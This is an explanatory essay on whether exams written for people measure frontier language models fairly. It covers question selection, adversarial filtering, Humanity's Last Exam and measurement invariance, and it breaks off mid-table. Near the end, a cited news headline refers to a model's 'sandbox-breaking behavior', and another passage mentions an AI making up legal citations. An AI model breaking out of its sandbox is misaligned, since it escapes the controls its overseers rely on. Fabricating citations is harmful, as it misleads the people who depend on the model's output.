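# Whether benchmarks designed for humans measure frontier language models fairly

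## Where the tests come from and what a fair test would be

In AI research, a benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, and people use it to compare AI systems. Many well-known benchmarks for language models are essentially exams. People wrote the questions, often for other people, about things they thought worth asking. Companies now cite the scores when they claim that a model matches or exceeds human ability. The scores may not support that claim, because an exam might overstate a model's ability or miss a large part of what it can do.

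A language model is a program trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a document. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes two stages of training for GPT-4, released that March. The model first learns to predict text from the internet and licensed collections. Developers then adjust it toward answers that people prefer, using reinforcement learning from human feedback. The prediction stage is not organized around a syllabus, and a token from a repair manual counts as much as one from a textbook, though OpenAI did mix in practice problems from two mathematics benchmarks. Even so, the ability to pass exams seems to come almost entirely from this stage. On the multiple-choice parts of its exams, OpenAI measured an average of 73.7% before the adjustment and 74.0% after it.

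### From human exams to model tests

*Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced the benchmark known as MMLU. It has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from elementary mathematics to professional law. Students gathered the questions by hand from free online sources, including practice questions for the US medical licensing exam and the Graduate Record Examination (GRE), a US test for graduate school admission. Each question has four options, so blind guessing scores 25% on average. The smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's model of that year, scored about the same as guessing, while the largest scored 43.9%.

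Comparing such a score with human performance requires a human baseline, which is the score of a specified group of people on the same benchmark. Hendrycks and colleagues gave two. Workers without special training, recruited through the online job marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk, got 34.5%. The team estimated that experts would get about 89.8%, without giving any experts the test. They based this estimate on the 95th-percentile candidate's score on the real exams where that was available (about 87% for the medical licensing questions) and made "an educated guess" where it wasn't.

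GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in 2023, and the benchmark is now saturated. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as saturated when the leading models' scores are too close to distinguish statistically and leave little room for improvement. The paper found high or very high saturation in 29 of the 60 benchmarks it examined. Its definition does not involve human performance, and a benchmark can still distinguish between models long after all of them have passed the human baseline.

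OpenAI went further than MMLU by testing GPT-4 on whole exams. It followed the official scoring methods as closely as it could and converted most of the results into percentiles of human candidates. It used past papers and commercial practice tests, and hired graders for the formal essays. The published table has 34 rows, and a few of them show how uneven the results were.

| Exam | GPT-4's score | Percentile among human candidates |
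|---|---|---|
| US biology olympiad, semifinal 2020 | 87 of 150 | 99th–100th |
| GRE, verbal | 169 of 170 | about 99th |
| Uniform Bar Exam (for US lawyers) | 298 of 400 | about 90th |
| GRE, writing | 4 of 6 | about 54th |
| Advanced Placement English Literature | 2 of 5 | 8th–22nd |
| AMC 10 (school mathematics contest) | 30 of 150 | 6th–12th |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | rating of 392 | below 5th |

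OpenAI described this as "human-level performance" on the majority of the exams, and the bar exam result became the famous one.

Test questions that are available online, or their answers, may end up in a model's training data. This is called contamination, and it can inflate the model's scores. *A Survey on Large Language Model Benchmarks* (Ni, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists these inflated scores among the field's three main problems. OpenAI searched GPT-4's training data for the exam questions and, for each exam, reported the lower of the model's scores with and without the matching questions.

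*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) raised a more basic objection to earlier benchmarks for image recognition and language. It argued that if a benchmark really tested a general ability, its makers would have chosen the tasks systematically or from a theory of that ability. Instead, the benchmarks were "samples of convenience", built from whatever the team could easily get. The objection concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability it claims to measure. The same objection can be made against MMLU, since much of its content was chosen because it was freely available online. The people who set the original exams did have reasons for their questions. But medical boards, for example, choose questions with the training of doctors in mind, and their reasons may not apply to a language model.

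### How a question gets into a benchmark

Suppose a team wants to test knowledge of botany, and one of its members sits down to write an item about edelweiss. (The case is invented; the steps are real.)

Choosing a subject, such as botany, is the first step in narrowing what a test measures. Hendrycks and colleagues wanted subjects that people have an incentive to learn, and they deliberately passed over the abilities "that almost every child has", because models were already close to human level on several tests of common sense. Choosing by subject therefore excludes skills that everyone has, since no school needs to examine them, and skills that hardly anyone has a use for, such as telling which of two hundred languages a scrap of text is in.

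Then the test author has to think of questions, and salient facts come to mind, the ones people notice, value and ask about. For edelweiss, these include its genus, where it grows and whether one may pick it. Nobody thinks to ask what a souvenir seller in Zermatt charged for a pressed flower in 1890. A large collection of text has a long tail of very many such facts, each of which comes up rarely. Judging what a model knows only by the questions that occurred to the test author is a form of availability bias. It could understate or overstate the model's knowledge, depending on whether the model is better or worse on the facts nobody thought to ask about.

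The answer must also be short and easy to check. Hendrycks and colleagues used multiple choice because free text is hard to grade and has no standard metric. Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, instead introduced SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions where a grader marks each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Each question must have a single, indisputable answer. *HalluLens* (2025), a paper on a later benchmark, lists the other conditions, including that the answer must not change over time and must be supported by evidence. These conditions allow "Which genus does edelweiss belong to?" but exclude "Why has edelweiss become scarce in some valleys?", along with other questions that call for explanation or judgement and any task that produces a long piece of work.

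A reviewer needs something to check a test item against before approving it, which favours facts already published somewhere easy to find. About 3,500 of SimpleQA's 4,326 questions have Wikipedia among their sources, according to *HalluLens*. That figure reflects question writers' habits as well as any checking, but both favour easily found facts. Review also tends to exclude facts that only a specialist could confirm and questions on which competent reviewers disagree.

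The last step is adversarial filtering, in which the builders drop items that current models answer correctly. Wei and colleagues collected their questions adversarially against GPT-4's responses, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions, also screened its questions against leading models. This step probably removes the edelweiss item, because a model of that class is likely to know the genus. The builders might replace it with a question about the year a botanist first placed the plant in that genus. Filtering has a sound purpose, since an item that every model gets right can't help to rank them. But after filtering, a score of 40% on the remaining items doesn't estimate the share of botany, or even of botany questions, that a model can handle.

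Test builders have also looked for items that are trivial for people but hard for models. Ni and colleagues describe the wrong answers in HellaSwag, a 2019 test of common sense, as plausible on the surface but absurd to anyone who knows how everyday events go. GPT-4 scored 95.3% on the test in 2023.

### Three meanings of "fair"

People may mean different things when they call a benchmark fair or unfair, and a test can be fair in one sense but not in another.

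One complaint is that a benchmark's items don't represent the tasks the claim is about. Those tasks, weighted by how much each should count, are called the task distribution. On the bar exam, a mismatch probably favours the model. Martínez (2023), in *Re-Evaluating GPT-4’s Bar Exam Performance*, points out that lawyers don't spend their days on multiple-choice questions, and that the exam covers general law rather than the law of any particular state. He estimates that GPT-4 scored at about the 79th percentile of first-time candidates on the multiple-choice half and about the 42nd on the written half. If written work should count for more in measuring ability at legal practice, the combined result overstates GPT-4's ability. SimpleQA has the opposite bias if it is treated as a survey of factual knowledge. Its creators looked for questions that GPT-4 got wrong, so GPT-4's score must understate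 the share of ordinary short questions it can answer.

Another complaint is that the same item measures different abilities in people and models, a failure of what psychometricians call measurement invariance. Hendrycks and colleagues found an example in GPT-3, which could state the order of operations in arithmetic but completed "(1 + 1) × 2 =" with 3. A pupil who can recite the rule can nearly always do that sum, so an examiner may reasonably ask for the rule and infer the skill. An examiner who did the same with GPT-3 would have credited it with a skill it lacked. A test can also underestimate a model, for example by asking how many times a letter occurs in a word. A person can see the letters, but a model receives the word as one or a few tokens and has to recover the spelling before it can count, so a wrong answer may be no evidence that it counts badly.

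The remaining complaint is that models and people take the tests under different conditions. Candidates sit the bar exam without books, whereas Martínez argues that GPT-4 in effect takes it with the book open, because its parameters hold so much of the text it trained on. One could reply that candidates who have studied for months also remember much of the material, and that the difference is one of quantity. That reply is harder to make about the prompts. OpenAI put worked examples from a similar exam, with exemplary explanations, before each multiple-choice question, while human candidates practise on worked examples but don't have them during the exam. Martínez found that this kind of help raised GPT-4's bar score significantly compared with giving it the question alone.

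Test conditions can also put the model at a disadvantage. For versions that couldn't process images, OpenAI replaced the pictures in multiple-choice questions with a meaningless filename. On the Advanced Placement statistics exam, a common failure was to reply, reasonably, that no one could determine the answer without the graph. On the quantitative part of the GRE, GPT-4 scored at about the 80th percentile with the images and about the 62nd without them.

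### The score and the lead over people

All of these faults can affect two quantities. A model's absolute score represents how much of some range of tasks it can do. Its lead over people, which may be negative, is the difference between its score and that of a stated group. A test can distort one of these quantities without distorting the other.

GPT-3 scored 43.9% on MMLU, 9.4 points above the crowd workers and 45.9 points below the estimate for experts. The bar exam shows more sharply how a model's standing depends on the people it is compared with. GPT-4's score of 298 is near the 90th percentile on a chart for a February sitting in Illinois, but most people who sit the exam in February have already failed it in July. Martínez finds that the same score is at about the 68th percentile on the chart for a July sitting. He estimates that it is at about the 62nd among first-time candidates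 and the 45th or 48th (his paper gives both figures) among those who passed. He also doubts the grading of the essays, and therefore the score itself, but the fall from the 90th percentile to below the 50th comes only from changing the comparison group.

An exam can also understate a model's ability but still show correctly how far it leads a person. Suppose a model would correctly answer 80% of all the botany questions one might reasonably ask, and a keen amateur would answer 60%. An exam made up of the harder questions might lower their scores to 50% and 30%. The 50% would badly understate the model's knowledge of botany, but its 20-point lead over the amateur would be accurate.

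## How the choice of questions shapes the score

The model and the amateur each scored 30 points lower on the harder botany exam, so the measured lead was still correct. With real questions, the two drops will rarely be equal. A little algebra shows what the difference between the drops depends on.

### The selection formula

Take a population of tasks, such as all short factual questions about botany, and let $p(x)$ be the weight that task $x$ carries in the claim someone wants to make. Suppose tasks are drawn from this population in proportion to their weights, and let $s(x)$ be the chance that task $x$, once drawn, enters the test. Let $a(x)$ be the chance that the model gets task $x$ right, and $h(x)$ the chance that a given person does. The model's true average accuracy is $E[a]$, where $E$ is the average over the population weighted by $p$.

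Choosing questions changes the weights. A task that the test's authors are twice as likely to include counts twice as much in the score, so the expected score is

$$\text{expected score} = \frac{E[s \cdot a]}{E[s]}$$

The covariance of two quantities measures whether they rise and fall together. Its definition is $\mathrm{Cov}(s,a) = E[s \cdot a] - E[s]\,E[a]$, and substituting this into the line above gives

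$$\text{expected score} = E[a] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,a)}{E[s]}$$

The score is higher than the true average when test designers tend to pick tasks the model can do, and lower when they tend to pick tasks it can't. The formula divides by $E[s]$ because only relative preference matters. Doubling every task's chance of being included makes the test longer but doesn't change the bias. If a task's chance of being included is unrelated to the model's accuracy on it, the covariance is zero, and even a short test is right on average.

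The same steps work for the person, with $h$ in place of $a$. Subtracting one result from the other gives the lead:

$$\text{expected lead on the test} = E[a-h] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(s,\,a-h)}{E[s]}$$

The error in the model's measured lead over the person depends on whether the benchmark has too many tasks where that lead is unusually large or unusually small. Choosing mostly easy tasks can inflate the model's score while leaving the lead about right.

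### An invented example

Suppose there are 1,000 facts, all with the same weight. The numbers are made up.

| | Well-known facts | Obscure facts |
|---|---|---|
| How many there are | 100 | 900 |
| Share that enters the test | 50% | 1% |
| Model's accuracy | 95% | 40% |
| Person's accuracy | 60% | 2% |

The model can recall 45.5% of all the facts and the person 7.8%. But the test has 50 questions on well-known facts and only 9 on obscure ones, so the model scores 86.6% and the person 51.2%. The model's score is 41 points higher than the share of all facts it can recall.

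The model's lead over the person is about 35 points on the test, close to its true lead of 37.7 points. The model is 35 points ahead on well-known facts and 38 points ahead on obscure ones, so the mix of the two on the test hardly affects the lead. This is true only when the lead is measured in points. The model knows nearly six times as many facts as the person, but it gets only 1.7 times as many right on the test.

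In other cases, a test of familiar facts can make the model's lead look far too small or far too large. If the person were a quiz champion who knew 90% of the well-known facts and still only 2% of the obscure ones, the model's true lead would be 34.7 points, but the test would show 10. If the person stayed the same and the model knew only 10% of the obscure facts, the true lead would be 10.7 points, but the test would show 30.9. Nobody can tell whether a test understates or overstates the lead without some idea of how both sides do on the facts missing from it.

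### Why the questions people think of suit models

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman argued in *Availability: A Heuristic for Judging Frequency and Probability* (1973) that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. When they asked whether K is more often the first or third letter of an English word, most people chose the first, because it is easier to think of words by how they begin. In ordinary English text, K is more often the third letter. A test author thinking about what there is to know about alpine plants searches memory in the same way, and the facts that come to mind quickly can seem like most of the subject.

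By itself, this would only make a test narrow. It also inflates the score because the facts that people like to ask about are the ones they write about, and developers train models on that writing. Each time a statement recurs in the training text, the training procedure can adjust the model further toward producing it. A fact recorded only in a single ledger gives it one such chance, or none if nobody scanned the ledger. Human interest therefore raises both $s$ and $a$, and their covariance is positive.

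People read some of the same books and websites, so $h$ also rises with $s$. Whether a test of familiar facts inflates models' scores relative to people's depends on how quickly each group's accuracy drops as facts become more obscure. Surveys such as BeQu and LLMPEDIA, which use no prewritten questions, offer evidence about how quickly it drops for models.

Questions within a subject are also written to suit people. Candidates in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a US school contest that has become a common test for models, work without calculators. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) points out that AIME problems therefore use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. Success on them wouldn't predict success on the same problems with larger numbers, where language models struggle. If a score is taken to measure mathematical ability with numbers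 of any size, it overstates the ability of a model that has to calculate unaided. This is less of a problem for a model that can run code. The score may not overstate a model's lead over people, though, since people without calculators also struggle with large numbers, perhaps more than the model does.

Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and treated the items in each one as a sample from a much larger set of possible items. Only 17.1% of the benchmarks used any random sampling, in which the builders define a space of tasks and draw from it at random, and 7.0% used only random sampling. Another 12.3% consisted entirely of material that was easy to obtain. Of the methods they list, only random sampling makes the covariance zero by design, so the bias in most benchmarks is unknown, though not necessarily large. Readers who want to treat the score as an average over a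 wider set of tasks have to justify doing so themselves, because the builders didn't.

### Dropping the questions that models get right

Adversarial filtering reverses the bias. If the builders of the invented test keep only the questions the model missed, on average 2.5 questions about well-known facts and 5.4 about obscure ones remain. The model scores 0% if it gives the same answers again, while the person scores about 20%, provided that the two sides' errors are independent within each group of facts. The filtering alone turns the model's true lead of 38 points into a deficit of about 20 points.

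A second model with the same accuracy but independent errors would score about 57% on those leftover questions and appear far better than the first. In practice, models learn from similar text and tend to miss similar questions, so the gap should be smaller. Humanity's Last Exam gives some idea of how much smaller.

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) contains questions from nearly 1,000 specialists, who were offered co-authorship and a share of a $500,000 prize pool. One question is how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports, and another is which syllables in a verse of Biblical Hebrew are closed. Contributors tested each question on a panel of leading models before submitting it. They could submit a question with a short exact answer only if every model got it wrong. For multiple-choice questions, one model could answer correctly, to allow for a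 lucky guess.

The team logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers. So in roughly four out of five attempts, at least one model on the panel correctly answered a question that an expert had hoped would be too hard for the models. Some of the attempts may be reworded versions of the same question. After two rounds of review, the organizers put 2,500 questions in the public exam and kept others private.

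All eight models in the launch results could take the questions without images, and four of them had served on the panel.

| Model | On the filtering panel? | Launch score, text-only questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | 2.3% |
| Grok 2 | no | 3.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | yes | 4.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | yes | 4.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | no | 6.6% |
| o1 | yes | 7.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | no | 8.5% |
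| o3-mini (high) | no | 13.4% |

The panel models scored above zero because a model doesn't always give the same answer twice. If o1 gets a question right half the time, it has an even chance of getting it wrong during screening and then, if the question is kept, an even chance of getting it right in the exam. Phan and colleagues therefore warn against reading small changes in scores near zero as progress.

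Grok 2 wasn't on the panel but still scored only 3.2%, far lower than it would have if its errors were independent of the panel's. Models of that generation evidently found much the same questions hard, so the filter lowered scores across the whole generation and may have distorted the ranking within it less than the invented example suggests.

Riemer and Peter (2026), in *AI is failing ‘Humanity’s Last Exam’*, write of the launch results that "the low scores were the point". Phan and colleagues concede that the scores were low partly by design, but they also read them as evidence of a significant gap between models and human experts. The exam shows that experts could find thousands of questions that they could answer and the models couldn't. It can't show how large the gap is, because a question was included only if its writer knew the answer and the models failed. That rule alone put the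 question writers near 100% and the models near zero.

How a model compares with humans also depends on which humans are chosen. The tables of launch results list only models. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* puts human experts at around 90% in their own fields, but an expert on hummingbird tendons is unlikely to be an expert on Hebrew syllables too. Ninety per cent is at best the score of a large committee in which each question goes to the right member. Any single member would probably do very badly on the whole exam, so a model could score far below the committee but still well above each of its members.

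Filtering also raises the share of faulty questions. When the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, and the question passes the filter. If just 3% of the 70,000 attempts had had a wrong official answer and nearly all of those had passed, they would have made up about 16% of the 13,000 questions that passed. Human review should catch some, but reviewers didn't have to verify a solution if that would take more than five minutes. After an audit and repairs, Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with 15.4% of the official answers in the public set. For a sample from biology, chemistry and health, they found about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count. Disagreement doesn't prove that an official answer is wrong, but a model that always gave the best available answer might still score well below 100%.

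Top scores have since risen from 8% to 61%. Riemer and Peter reported a top score of 38.3% in January 2026, when the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) published the exam in the journal *Nature*. By 12 February the record was 48.4%, according to Live Science. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark*, a page of independent test results, ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first, at 61.4%. These figures come from different evaluators and may not be strictly comparable, but differences in method are unlikely to explain such a large rise.

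Riemer and Peter attribute the rise to developers treating the exam as a target, which they say has made the models better at this kind of question but not at much else. That may be part of the explanation. The organizers kept a private set of questions because comparing scores on it with scores on the public set could help show whether models have overfitted to the published questions. The comparison wouldn't detect training aimed at this kind of question in general.

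The 61.4% score probably understates how well Opus 5.5 would do on difficult expert questions in general, because the filter removed questions that older models could already answer. If Opus 5.5 got 95% of the discarded questions right, and its exam score held for all 13,000 questions that passed the filter, its accuracy on everything the experts originally tried would be about 89%. The 95% is an assumption, but it is hard to dispute that the overall accuracy would be higher than 61.4%.

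### Is there an unfiltered set of tasks?

Averaging over all possible tasks equally doesn't remove people's choices from the score, because someone still has to decide how many tasks of each kind to list. There are infinitely many questions of the form "Is this number even?" and infinitely many that ask for the prime factors of some gigantic number. Adding enough of the easy kind to the list brings a model's average close to 100%, and adding enough of the hard kind brings it close to zero.

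Existing collections don't offer a neutral starting point either. Wikipedia covers what its editors consider notable. The web contains what somebody bothered to write down, with popular things repeated thousands of times, and a sample of paid work contains what somebody was willing to pay for. A random draw from any of these can give a good estimate, but only for that collection.

The mix of questions affects how models compare even within a single exam. Riemer and Peter note that mathematics makes up 41% of Humanity's Last Exam, and it was o3-mini's best subject. On the text-only questions at launch, o3-mini led DeepSeek-R1 by 4.9 points. Giving the exam's eight subject groups equal weight cuts that lead to about 1.5 points, and on the humanities questions alone, DeepSeek-R1 led by 10.4% to 5.2%. Some of the groups are small, so the exact numbers are not very reliable. None of these weightings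 is the single correct one, so a claim about which model is better needs to specify the weighting it uses.

Raji and colleagues argue that no dataset can stand for general ability, because any dataset is "inherently specific, finite and contextual". They compare general benchmarks to a museum in a *Sesame Street* picture book that claims to hold everything in the whole wide world. Its rooms follow no system, and the door marked "Everything Else" leads outside. They contrast these benchmarks with the shared tests that researchers in speech recognition and machine translation began using in the 1980s. Each of those tests was tied to a practical job, so researchers could check the test against the job, which they can't do with a test of "language understanding".

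The problem with a general benchmark is that its builder has no defined population of questions to sample from, not that the benchmark is finite. A pollster can learn a good deal about a country by sampling a thousand people from a list of its population. Likewise, 2,500 questions drawn at random from a defined population would estimate a model's accuracy to within about two points. But "general ability" doesn't specify any $p$ in the formula, so there is no true average for the score to be close to. The argument of Raji and colleagues is therefore sound as an objection to claims of generality. It doesn't affect a claim such as "this model answers 86% of the questions on US medical licensing exams", and they don't deny that benchmarks are useful.

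Favoring questions that interest people can also be reasonably defended. If the aim is to measure how useful a model is to people, the facts they care about *should* count for more. What a souvenir seller charged for a pressed edelweiss in 1890 deserves almost no weight, and a test is not flawed for leaving it out. If people in the invented example needed well-known and obscure facts in a ratio of 50 to 9, the score of 86.6% would correctly measure how often the model could help them. The score is inflated by 41 points only when it is treated as a claim about all 1,000 facts.

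This reply justifies weighting by what people need, which differs from what they put in exams. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used complete real-world tasks. Riemer and Peter make a similar complaint about Humanity's Last Exam, which they consider almost no help to someone in customer service or project management who is choosing a model. They recommend that people write their own tests from their own work. Tests built from samples of paid work are an attempt to do this on a larger scale. ARC-AGI instead reflects a choice of $s$ that favors puzzles people find easy and models find hard.

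Models can also be useful in ways that an exam with an answer key can't measure. Every question in Humanity's Last Exam needs a known solution, so success on it can only show that a model matches what someone has already worked out. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that its model Fable 5.2 finished, largely on its own, a black-hole calculation from 2003 that had been too laborious to complete. If the claim is right, the answer was useful to physicists, but no contributor could have submitted the question because nobody knew the answer.

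## Whether an exam measures the same ability in a model as in a person

Even a perfectly random sample of botany questions wouldn't settle what a score on them means. A school treats a pupil's exam result as a sign of something wider than the ability to answer those questions, such as a grasp of plant biology that will carry over to next year's course. Examiners can support that interpretation with data on how earlier pupils with the same result did later, but data on pupils can't support the same interpretation of a model's result.

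### How examiners calibrate a test on people

Psychologists call the wider quality a latent trait, because they can't observe it and have to infer it from answers. They start with a theory of the trait, write items that should reflect it, and give the items to a sample of the people the test is for. Then they estimate how closely each item is tied to the trait, replace the weak items and try again. A common model of the score on a single item is

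$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $X_i$ is the score on item $i$, and $\xi$ is the test-taker's level of the trait. The intercept $\alpha_i$ is the expected score of someone whose level is zero, so a higher intercept means an easier item. The factor loading $\lambda_i$ is how much the expected score rises when the trait rises by one unit. An examiner learns almost nothing about the trait from an item with a loading near zero. The term $\varepsilon_i$ covers everything else that affects the answer, such as luck or a misread word.

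The estimates of $\alpha_i$ and $\lambda_i$ come from one population and may be wrong for another. Measurement invariance is the condition that the test works in the same way in both. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, use a definition that William Meredith published in 1993:

$$F(X \mid \xi, g) = F(X \mid \xi)$$

$F$ is the distribution of answers and $g$ is the group a test-taker belongs to. The condition means that test-takers with the same level of the trait have the same distribution of answers, whichever group they belong to. It still allows one group to be far more able than the other.

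Two candidates can get the same total on an exam even though their abilities differ. Suppose a physics exam has 20 items. On ten of them, candidates state a law, and on the other ten, they apply a law to a new problem. Let $\xi$ be the share of new physics problems that a candidate can solve. People tend to learn the laws and their uses together, so suppose that $\alpha = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$ for people on all 20 items. A person with $\xi = 0.7$ then has a 70% chance of answering each item correctly. Suppose also that a model has memorized every law, so that $\alpha = 1$ and $\lambda = 0$ for it on the first ten items, but $\alpha = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$ on the other ten, as for people.

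| Expected score | Person, ξ = 0.7 | Model, ξ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Laws stated | 7 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Problems solved | 7 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Total | 14 of 20 | 14 of 20 |

An examiner who relied on the human calibration would expect both to solve 70% of new problems, but the model would solve 40%. The model's total is still a correct count of what it can do on these 20 questions, but the comparison is wrong because the two score the same on the exam while the model is 30 points behind on the ability the examiner cares about. If the first ten items had instead tested something models do unusually badly, such as counting letters, the exam would have made the model look too weak.

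### A personality test given to GPT-4

Sühr and colleagues argue that it is a mistake to read a model's result on a human test as a measure of a human trait. They compare it to putting a heart-rate monitor on a robot arm and concluding from a reading of zero that the robot has died. The test items may be related to the trait differently in models, or models may not have the trait at all. They place the burden of proof on whoever interprets the scores as human traits, but they don't claim to prove that models lack intelligence or personality.

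The bar exam shows why this could matter in practice. A person who knows enough law to pass is unlikely to cite a precedent that doesn't exist, so passing gives some assurance of this even though the exam doesn't test it. We can't assume the same of a model that passes without checking. Sühr and colleagues link the publicity about models and the bar exam to misplaced trust, and mention three lawyers whom a US judge in Wyoming sanctioned for citing cases an AI had made up.

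Similar average scores are weak evidence that a model and people have a similar trait. In one reference sample, people's average scores on the five traits of a standard personality questionnaire ranged from 2.89 to 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. Such questionnaires score some statements in reverse. If half the statements are reversed, a model that answers 4 to everything scores 4 on one half and 2 on the other. Its average of 3 falls within that range, though it may have ignored what the statements said.

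An appendix to the paper compares factor loadings for the statement that the respondent "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things", which the questionnaire uses to measure open-mindedness. In a sample of 470 people, its loading on that trait was 0.60, so the trait accounted for about 36% of the variation in answers ($0.60^2$). Sühr and colleagues gave the 60-statement questionnaire to a 2023 version of GPT-4 a hundred times, at a setting that lets its answers vary. For GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so the trait accounted for about 6% of the variation. The statement's loading on neuroticism was almost as large (0.24), and none of its five loadings reached 0.3, the paper's threshold for a meaningful loading. The team had to leave out 18 statements because GPT-4 gave the same answer to each of them every time.

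This comparison is weak because the "population" is one model answering a hundred times, so the differences between runs come from random sampling and from earlier answers that stayed in its context. One person filling in the questionnaire a hundred times probably wouldn't reproduce the loadings found across 470 people either. Sühr and colleagues acknowledge that treating a model as a population is open to dispute and that nobody has settled what a representative sample of models would be. They also report that varying the answers in other ways, such as telling the model to play different personas, didn't lead to invariance. The evidence is good enough to show that GPT-4's answers shouldn't be read as a personality profile, but it bears less directly on exams, since a personality questionnaire has no right answers.

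### Do benchmark labels match what models do?

Most benchmark builders haven't run a test of this kind. Bean and colleagues found their 445 benchmarks by searching 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, and 29 experts recorded what each paper did. Just over half of the papers (53.4%) gave any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure. About a third (35.2%) compared their benchmark with others that test similar abilities, and 32.4% included a human baseline. A human baseline alone wouldn't have exposed the problem in the physics exam, because the totals were equal. Only 16.0% of the papers used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These shares are approximate, because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only moderately (0.524 on an index that corrects for chance).

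Researchers can also check the labels by comparing how models rank on different benchmarks. If two benchmarks both measure reasoning, they should rank models in roughly the same order, and a benchmark of something else should agree with them less. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks. Their main analysis used 48 of the benchmarks, after they dropped some that were saturated or had formatting problems. They measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are the same, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other.

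Benchmarks labelled "reasoning" agreed with benchmarks labelled "knowledge" about as well as they agreed with one another. For each pair of benchmarks, the team also predicted held-out individual answers, first from a single ability per model and then from two separate abilities. It judged the predictions by AUROC, the chance that a correctly answered item gets a higher predicted chance of success than a wrongly answered one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Using two abilities instead of one raised AUROC by 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks. The answers therefore gave no reason to treat reasoning and knowledge as separate abilities in these models.

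When Desai and colleagues compared reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks, a shared answer format (such as multiple choice) predicted similar model rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept. BBQ, a well-known test of social bias, also seems to measure something other than social bias. One item describes Maria and John going to the gym together and asks who is strong, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. A model may answer "John" because it is prejudiced or because it reasons badly. Models' rankings by accuracy on BBQ matched their rankings on reasoning benchmarks more closely than their rankings on other bias benchmarks.

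*Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (Zan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sorted 37 benchmarks into six human abilities and 11 narrower ones, then regrouped them by how similarly they ranked 52 models with fewer than 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Some of the human categories matched the new groups. Two mathematics benchmarks gave rankings that correlated at 0.855, and most of the exam-based benchmarks agreed closely. But the three summarization benchmarks fell into three different groups, and one test of common sense correlated with two others at only 0.2 and 0.058.

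Zan and colleagues had no people take the tests, so these results don't show that people's abilities are organized differently. Their human categories came from surveys of the field and the benchmarks' own descriptions. Two of the three summarization benchmarks are in Chinese and the third is in English, so the split could reflect language as much as any difference in summarizing. Still, Desai and colleagues also found that summarization stood apart from the other capability labels.

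The two studies otherwise seem to disagree, since one found abilities merging and the other found some of them splitting. Model size could explain part of this. Zan and colleagues tested only small models because they expected size to dominate the rankings if they included larger ones. The open models in the 2026 study ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, and the largest are likely to beat the smallest on almost anything.

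In his Oxford master's thesis, *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2025) examines factor models, a method from human ability testing. When researchers apply them to a large set of benchmark results, one factor accounts for most of the differences between language models, and Kearns finds that this factor appears to stand in for model size. He built a statistical model in which size affects a set of capabilities and the capabilities affect the scores, with room for measurement error. On results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of language models, his model fitted better than the standard factor model once its simplicity was taken into account. It also predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than an existing method that extracts capabilities from benchmark scores without allowing for measurement error.

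People's results on different mental tests correlate too, and psychologists have long summarized the overlap as a general factor. But the general factor in people may not be the same as the one in models. Kearns notes that human populations have no counterpart to the laws that relate a model's size to its performance. All of these studies compare models with models, so they help explain what a model's own score means but don't measure its lead over people.

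### Are the same questions hard for both?

If an exam works the same way for people and models, models should tend to fail the items that people find hard. This prediction of measurement invariance is easier to check. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had the data to do so in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, though their main question was different.

In their main experiment, they gave 21 models questions from four exams, along with the correct answers, and asked how hard each question would be for students. The exams' designers had already measured each question's difficulty with real candidates, including more than 300 medical students for each US medical licensing question. The models' estimates correlated with the measured difficulty at 0.28 on average. GPT-5 averaged 0.34 across the four exams, and the best model, GPT-4.1, reached only 0.44.

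A model could find the same questions hard as students do but lack a teacher's skill at judging what students will struggle with. Its difficulty estimates also can't replace a record of its own mistakes. When Li and colleagues used each model's difficulty ratings to predict which questions that model would get wrong, the average AUROC was 0.56, close to guessing, and GPT-5 reached 0.67.

The paper does report which questions the models failed. Li and colleagues treated the 21 models as a class of students and estimated each item's difficulty for that class with the Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing:

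$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the test-taker's ability and $\beta$ is the item's difficulty. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has an even chance of answering correctly. The team compared the $\beta$ values for models with the difficulty measured for people.

| Exam | Correlation between difficulty for models and for people | Hardest third for people: share of items that over 90% of models got right |
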